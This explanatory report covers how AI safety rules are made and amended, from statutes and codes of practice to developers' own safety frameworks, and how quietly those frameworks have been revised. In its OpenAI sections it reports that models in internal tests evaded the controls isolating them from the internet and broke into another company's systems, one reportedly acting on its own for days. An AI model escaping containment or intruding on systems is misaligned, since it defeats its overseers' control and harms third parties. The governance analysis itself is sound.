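# How AI governance rules are set and changed when private developers write most safety norms

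## What counts as a rule for AI, and who has the power to change it

AI governance is the laws, standards, official permissions and company policies that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governance is broader than government. In *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, McGinnis (2020) uses the term for the processes through which a group makes, carries out, interprets and reforms its collective decisions, and he includes corporations and voluntary organisations among the participants. Corporations play an unusually large part in governing AI. Since late 2023, the companies that train the most capable models have published policies on how they test those models for catastrophic dangers, and California and New York have since made it a legal requirement to publish such a policy.

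Who can change these rules matters as much as what they contain. A developer can decide internally to relax a safeguard in its own policy, but relaxing the same safeguard in a state law requires a legislative vote.

### Compute, frontier developers and severe risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. It defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures a chip's speed, not the total operations used in training. This common mistake does not affect the rest of the comparison.

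A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some laws put this definition in numerical terms. CSIS found that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a threshold for revenue or compute cost. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and lets officials designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk.

Severe risks are risks of mass casualties or very large economic loss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists four features of a risk that calls for special treatment: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, the harm would be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Its members' policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on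 AI systems that act against people's intentions or speed up their own development. According to CSIS, current US state bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition is broader and includes rights violations and environmental harm.

### Six instruments and three questions

Rules for AI take six main forms, some legal and some not. They can be told apart by who wrote the rule, who can amend it, and what happens when someone breaks it.

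A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53). It also needed the approval of the governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a stricter predecessor, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed S.B. 53 a year later. The legislature must pass another act to amend S.B. 53. If a developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty in court.

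In the American sense, a regulation is a rule that an executive agency makes under a power granted by statute. The agency can amend theregulation without going back to the legislature, as long as it stays within that power, and breaking the regulation carries legal penalties, much as breaking the statute would. The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council of member states passed it as legislation, so it belongs with the statutes in terms of who made it and how it is amended.

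Recognised standards bodies issue technical standards, which their committees write and revise by consensus. Departing from a standard is not in itself unlawful, but a firm that does so may lose a certificate or a customer. Where the law treats compliance with a standard as evidence of compliance with the law, the firm may have to prove that it complies with the law some other way.

The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 works similarly. The European Commission's AI Office convened independent experts to draft it, and companies choose whether to sign. Departing from the code does not in itself break the law, but a signatory that does so loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties apply to the company whether or not it signed. Changing the code requires another round of drafting and official assessment.

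A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and a licence condition is a term attached to that permission. The authority that grants the licence writes the conditions and can change them or withdraw the licence. Breaching a condition can turn a lawful export into an offence. In the United States, such licences matter mainly for exports of advanced chips. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but the White House's June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

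A company commitment is a single statement in a developer's safety framework, the published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. The developer writes its commitments and can amend them. If it breaks one, it usually faces only criticism and lost trust, unless a statute imposes a penalty. California law, for example, penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks.

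A bare commitment may not be a rule at all. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, uses a two-part definition in which a rule specifies what certain actors may, must or must not do, and people obey or enforce it to at least some minimum degree. Below that degree it is only a guideline or an empty gesture, though Cole concedes that nobody can fix the point objectively. A company commitment may easily meet the first part ("must test before release") without establishing whether anyone will obey or enforce it. "Norm" is therefore the safer word for what developers write, meaning an expectation about conduct that they state or follow, whether or not any law enforces it.

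### Rules of conduct and rules of change

The standard account of how rules change comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart distinguishes primary rules, which require people to do or not do certain things, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules.

To show why a society needs rules about its rules as well as rules of conduct, Hart imagines a community that has only rules of conduct. Its members have no way to settle doubts about what the rules are. Disputes over whether someone has broken a rule drag on because nobody has the authority to decide them. Nobody can deliberately change a rule either, since practices become obligatory, and obligations lapse, only gradually. Hart proposes a remedy for each defect. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count. A rule of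 adjudication empowers someone to decide whether a rule has been broken. A rule of change empowers a person or body to introduce new rules of conduct and eliminate old ones, and it may leave that power unlimited or limit it by procedure.

California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework is a rule of conduct. The state constitution's procedure for passing bills is a rule of change, because it governs how that requirement is made and amended. A safety framework can contain both kinds of rule, such as a commitment to test whether a model would help bioweapon makers (conduct) and a clause requiring the board to approve revisions (change).

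The weak point of safety frameworks is that the company bound by one also has the power to amend it, not that they are rigid like the rules in Hart's imaginary community. Hart points out that legislators, too, are commonly bound by the statutes they enact, but a legislature has to follow a public procedure, and a court decides whether someone has broken the statute. A promise is probably a closer comparison, since Hart argues that promising involves an elementary form of the same rule-making power. Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but a developer can release itself by loosening its framework.

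According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, Hart also held that a legal system exists only if its officials accept the rules of change and adjudication as common public standards for their own behaviour. Executives and directors are the closest thing a safety framework has to officials. If they regard its amendment clause as a formality, the clause limits very little, however strict its wording.

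### Three levels of decision

Elinor Ostrom (2005), a political scientist who studied how communities govern shared resources, divided decisions into three levels. At the operational level, people act day to day under the existing rules. At the collective-choice level, they make those rules. At the constitutional level, they decide who may make rules and how.

Cole illustrates the levels with Prohibition. At the constitutional level, the Eighteenth Amendment banned the production, transport and sale of alcohol in the United States. Congress added detail and exceptions one level below, in a statute called the Volstead Act. At the operational level, Americans complied at first and then turned to black markets. The disorder that followed led Congress and the states to repeal the amendment in 1933. Behaviour can therefore force a change in the rules that constrain it.

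AI has examples at each level:

- Operational: a developer's staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with the company's thresholds, and decide whether to release it.
- Collective-choice: California's legislature passes S.B. 53, or a company's leadership adopts a new version of its safety framework.
- Constitutional: Congress considers whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 it debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it; in March 2026 the White House again recommended a federal law that would displace them.

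The last example would be an ordinary act of Congress, but it belongs at the constitutional level because it would decide who holds the power to write AI rules. Pressure from below is visible in AI as well. After Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026, amid reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, CSIS reports. This led to the voluntary order of June.

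### The governance triangle

Hart and Ostrom explain what a power to change rules is, but they do not give a quick way to see which groups hold it. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, provide one by drawing a triangle with states, firms and civil society at its corners. They place each scheme according to each group's share in governing it. Schemes that one group dominates go near a corner, schemes that two groups govern jointly go along a side, and schemes that all three govern go in the middle, which makes seven zones. "Civil society" here covers every private actor except the firms that the scheme regulates, so it includes universities, labour unions and research nonprofits.

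Abbott and Snidal developed their criterion for labour, human rights and environmental schemes, but it applies fairly easily to AI. Applying it to five AI rules gives roughly the following results.

- S.B. 53 sits at the states' corner. Companies and advocates lobbied over the text, but only the legislature and the governor could enact it.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, sits at the firms' corner, where Abbott and Snidal put the labour code of the clothing company Gap.
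- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, lie between states and firms. CSIS thinks they probably grew out of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, goes on the same side. Abbott and Snidal place its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, there.
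- The EU Code of Practice belongs in the middle, though nearer to the states, since the AI Office ran the process while companies, academics and civil society groups contributed to it.

These positions are approximate, and they show who participates, not how much legal force a rule has. They can also change. Anthropic's policy, for example, was purely a firm's scheme until legislatures began to require such policies. Few AI rules on severe risk fall on the side between firms and civil society, where Abbott and Snidal found the most activity in their own fields, from bodies such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber.

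The same article distinguishes two kinds of standards. With many technical standards, such as a common plug, each firm gains by following the standard because others do. With regulatory standards, each firm benefits from the others' restraint but is tempted to skimp on its own. Most safety commitments are of the second kind. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to admitting this when it warns that fixed safety baselines could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

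### What it means that developers write most safety norms

Private developers wrote most of the existing detailed norms on which dangerous capabilities to test for, what level of capability is too dangerous without further protection, and which safeguards are required at that level. States wrote the disclosure duties, liability rules and trade controls.

The first safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR, a research nonprofit, published a primer on them. More than a dozen companies followed after the Seoul commitments. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They note that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

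The statutes fit the same pattern. All nine texts that CSIS compared require developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Legislatures set the outer limits, such as how many deaths make a harm catastrophic, but largely leave developers to decide which test results signal that a model could cause such harm. More demanding proposals were less successful. S.B. 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully has not reappeared in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and mandatory outside evaluation was removed from both S.B. 53 and New York's law before they were enacted. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

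The claim that developers write most safety norms is a judgment about who supplied the detail, not a count of clauses. It covers only severe risks, not privacy or discrimination, where public authorities have long written their own rules. Developers also had outside help. The Frontier Model Forum credits experts in government and academia, and practices borrowed from nuclear energy and finance. The forum speaks for the developers, so it may somewhat overstate how widely they consulted, but METR's early role is clear. The EU Code of Practice is an exception because people outside the companies wrote it. Illinois has also gone beyond usual industry practice by requiring outside evaluation in its S.B. 315.

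A developer can write its own norms, but they cannot override a government order. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

In the table, the power to amend means the power to change the text itself.

| Instrument | AI example | Who writes it | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
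| Statute | California's S.B. 53 | State legislature, with the governor's signature | The legislature, by a new act; Congress can displace it but not edit it |
| Regulation | US rules on chip exports | The Commerce Department, under powers from Congress | The department, within those powers; Congress, by statute |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | A committee of national standards bodies | The same bodies, by consensus and vote |
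| Code of practice | EU Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the AI Office convened | A new drafting round under the AI Office, with official assessment |
| Licence condition | Terms of a chip export licence | The licensing authority | The licensing authority |
| Company commitment | A clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The developer | The developer |

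## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, following a proposal METR made the same year. OpenAI then introduced a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR first compared such policies in August 2024, when only three were available.

By signing the Seoul commitments, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen signed at the summit and four later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, and six, including Mistral AI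 and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The twelve frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon cover AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's mostly covers more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

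### From threshold to consequence

A typical framework is a chain of if-then statements. It starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make severe harm much more likely if a model had it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The developer then tests its models against the threshold, usually during training and again before and after release. The test has to draw out everything the model can do, or it may miss a dangerous ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and others limit what users can do with it, for instance by filtering dangerous requests. If the safeguards are missing, the developer holds back the release, or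 stops development, until they are ready.

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development whether or not it plans to release the model.

Not every framework includes every step. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but only eight have both, because Magic's lacks a halting condition and Naver's lacks thresholds. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. This is a serious gap, because if testing misses a capability, none of the later steps happen. The wording also varies in strength. Meta writes that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce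 the risk, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### How the twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion and gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score.

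Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

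The gap is widest in governance, possibly because companies can copy governance from older industries but are still inventing methods of analysing AI risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate".

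Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with others that have decades of practice, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They checked whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a company's score may not reflect its behaviour. The 54% is still harder to dismiss than the 18%, because it includes only practices that at least one developer had already put in writing.

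### One threshold in detail

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development illustrates how the chain works. The wording here comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

The worry is that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where sudden progress might threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

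The acceleration condition is met only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, overall AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, explains much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

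Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls effective scaleup, is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Gains multiply from one year to the next, so two normal years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The threshold therefore requires something like an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling the normal yearly gain to 18-fold would fall far short. Doubling researchers' productivity might also fall short, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

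No single test can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic weighs the evidence and publishes its reasoning. The result can still be uncertain. METR saw extensive private data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to METR's findings, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the threshold uses a different baseline.

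On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

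Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold include ambitious security projects, AI-assisted monitoring of all critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its product or a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

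A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which has limited consequences. If Anthropic's public risk report on such a model omits too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions, the company must obtain an external review. It must delay development and deployment only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Because the label "highly capable" applies to models, not companies, a finding about future models leaves it unclear when the duty to obtain a review begins.

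### Who may change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can object to changes but not veto them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice or invite comments.

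The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. As checks on this, staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. The group may also review the company's decisions about particular models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI covers its regulatory duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own process for updates and approval. That document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI moved from its voluntary framework to its terms of service in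 2025. Anthropic, too, deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so a company can amend its voluntary framework without necessarily amending the text it writes for regulators.

All twelve developers in METR's comparison, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, provide for updates to their frameworks, but far fewer specify who is responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned no such officer. For most of the twelve companies, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision on steps such as a pause, or who could veto them.

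A company can also loosen a rule by reading it narrowly. In February 2026 safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after OpenAI models had reportedly operated on their own for days while breaking into another company's systems. That behavior would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrow reading. Unless a state takes up such a dispute under a statute, nobody outside the company has the authority to end it, which is close to the defect that Hart saw in a community without rules of adjudication.

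### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic had loosened its policy before 2026, mostly in small ways. In its account of version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests, Anthropic said. In May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders.

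Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and version 2.0 reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment and stopped listing in advance the controls that future models would need. Those lists had been part of its "AI Safety Levels", a term it now uses only for protections already in place.

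The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-funded attackers.

Three additions partly make up for the loss. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match the combined findings of participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic promises to try not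 to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. It must admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

The third addition is external review, which Anthropic so far calls an experiment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of reviewers and to request a review. In its November review, METR saw material that other outsiders do not see and publicly disagreed with the company, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted a lot from METR's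 related analysis of Anthropic's pace, and acknowledged that this made the analysis harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence the others. Anthropic concluded that such a pause could leave the world less safe. It also argued that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough.

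Reactions from outside the company were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, concludes that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies respond. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and draw competitors towards better safety practices, but he argues that this also draws them into a faster race, which is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate.

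Much of the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise when doing so hurt the company. If it would have broken the promise anyway, it gave up little and became more candid. If it would have kept it, it gave up a real restraint, and did so early, since Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning, but without the promise they have less basis for predicting when the company will stop.

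Nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic did partly stop. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and asks for legislation that would require similar ones. The pause is evidence that a developer can show restraint without being required to, but competitors and the public cannot tell from it how long the restraint will last.

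### When a competitor goes first

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if a competitor has already released a comparable model without it. The reasoning is that withholding dangerous help protects few people if it is already available elsewhere.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to account for rivals' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder described a narrower clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. If any increase counts, OpenAI could rarely use the clause, because a second unprotected model nearly always gives somebody new access, but it could use the clause often if small increases do not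 count.

Anthropic's clause requires disclosure and, in some cases, approval. It applies when the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other AI systems already pose. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, so the Trust has a veto here. But the board only has to consult the Trust to amend the policy, so it could remove that veto without the Trust's consent.

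A developer's choice of baseline for a threshold can have a similar effect. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is arguably no longer true once a competitor's model enables the same scenario. Google DeepMind measures added harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not move the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry also has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so the company's marginal-risk clause can change the safeguards it requires but not whether a model meets the threshold.

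| Developer | Point of comparison | What a competitor's release can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks that other AI systems already pose | The case for going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI | A competitor's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards required, if overall risk does not increase |
| Meta | What the model would "uniquely enable" | Arguably, whether the model reaches the threshold |
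| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | Nothing in the threshold itself |

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite both, although none of them has shown that the result is safe. Anthropic has a clause that pushes toward stronger standards instead. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay a model in the meantime.

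### OpenAI after July 2026

Safeguards that apply only at release do not prevent harm that occurs before it. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible had not been released, and only OpenAI's own researchers could use it.

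On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company made close monitoring of model output mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing, and admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI also paused some training. It had also found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

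Two weeks later, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this decision under the existing framework, while the rewrite was under way.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its new practices on November 18. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It believes that training frontier models without live internet access is responsible, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. OpenAI held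 back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time.

Most of these measures apply before release, so they address the weakness that the July incident exposed. But the November post describes what OpenAI does and is not a revised framework with thresholds and an amendment procedure. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite it announced in August.

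## How far outsiders can see a framework change

Anyone can read a developer's current safety framework, but to judge whether the developer has kept its earlier promises, an outsider also has to know how the text has changed. Developers vary widely in how much they reveal about these changes. Stelling and colleagues warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured this problem as the share of meaningful changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account of a revision.

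### What counts as a change

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that have published one, along with nine companion documents and every account a developer gave of its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, which made 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The comparison covered 710 commitments.

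Zhu compared each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one and coded it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Commitments with no counterpart in the older text were coded as added. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

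The calculation includes only material changes. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what must follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that follows "for example" is not material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "including" is, because that list defines the commitment's scope.

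Zhu then classified the change by what the developer's own account of the revision disclosed. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but omits the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its subject.

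Microsoft announced one of its framework changes only in part. It used to promise to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, and the 2026 version requires a discussion at least every twelve months. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader of the changelog learns that the schedule changed, but not that the maximum interval doubled.

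### The silent revision rate

The measure comes in two forms, which differ in how they treat partially announced changes:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 shows how the calculation works. Zhu found 86 material changes: 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated, 4 that it strengthened and 26 that it added. Anthropic announced 28 of these changes, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

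Anthropic announced the best-known change, the end of its unconditional promise to pause, in its post on the new version. A less prominent change was to when a model needs a full assessment. Version 2.2 required one after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced the replacement, a risk report every three to six months, but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

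Among the changes it did not announce, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards than the baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, where they are less specific, and its account of version 3.0 does not point readers to that document. The policy's changelog does not describe these changes either. Its entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them is a link to the post, while the entry for the much smaller revision of July 2026 lists five separate changes.

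Eight of the twelve pairs came with some kind of account, and together they contain 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 were silent on the strict reading (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 35%). The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a framework has three commitments on a topic that the changelog covers in one line, counting them separately raises the rate. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the developer's account identified any change in it. This more generous count lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The developers' accounts still did not fully identify any change in about half of the sections that had changed.

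### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu traced 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, not counting additions. In 230 of them, or 75% (70% to 80%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Excluding the mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, and including these lowers the share of weakenings to just under half. The count also gives every commitment the same weight, although a promise to pause development matters far more than a promise to review a document once a year.

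Revisions often removed numbers from thresholds. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that had accelerated AI development, or could accelerate it, to the point where progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, covers only models that have already been used this way, and requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu coded the change as partially announced, so it counts as silent only on the strict reading.

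The revision removed both the "2x" figure and the baseline years. The figure was arguably only an example, since it followed "e.g." and Zhu's own rule treats such wording as illustrative. But without a number or a fixed period for comparison, outsiders have little basis for arguing that a model has crossed the threshold.

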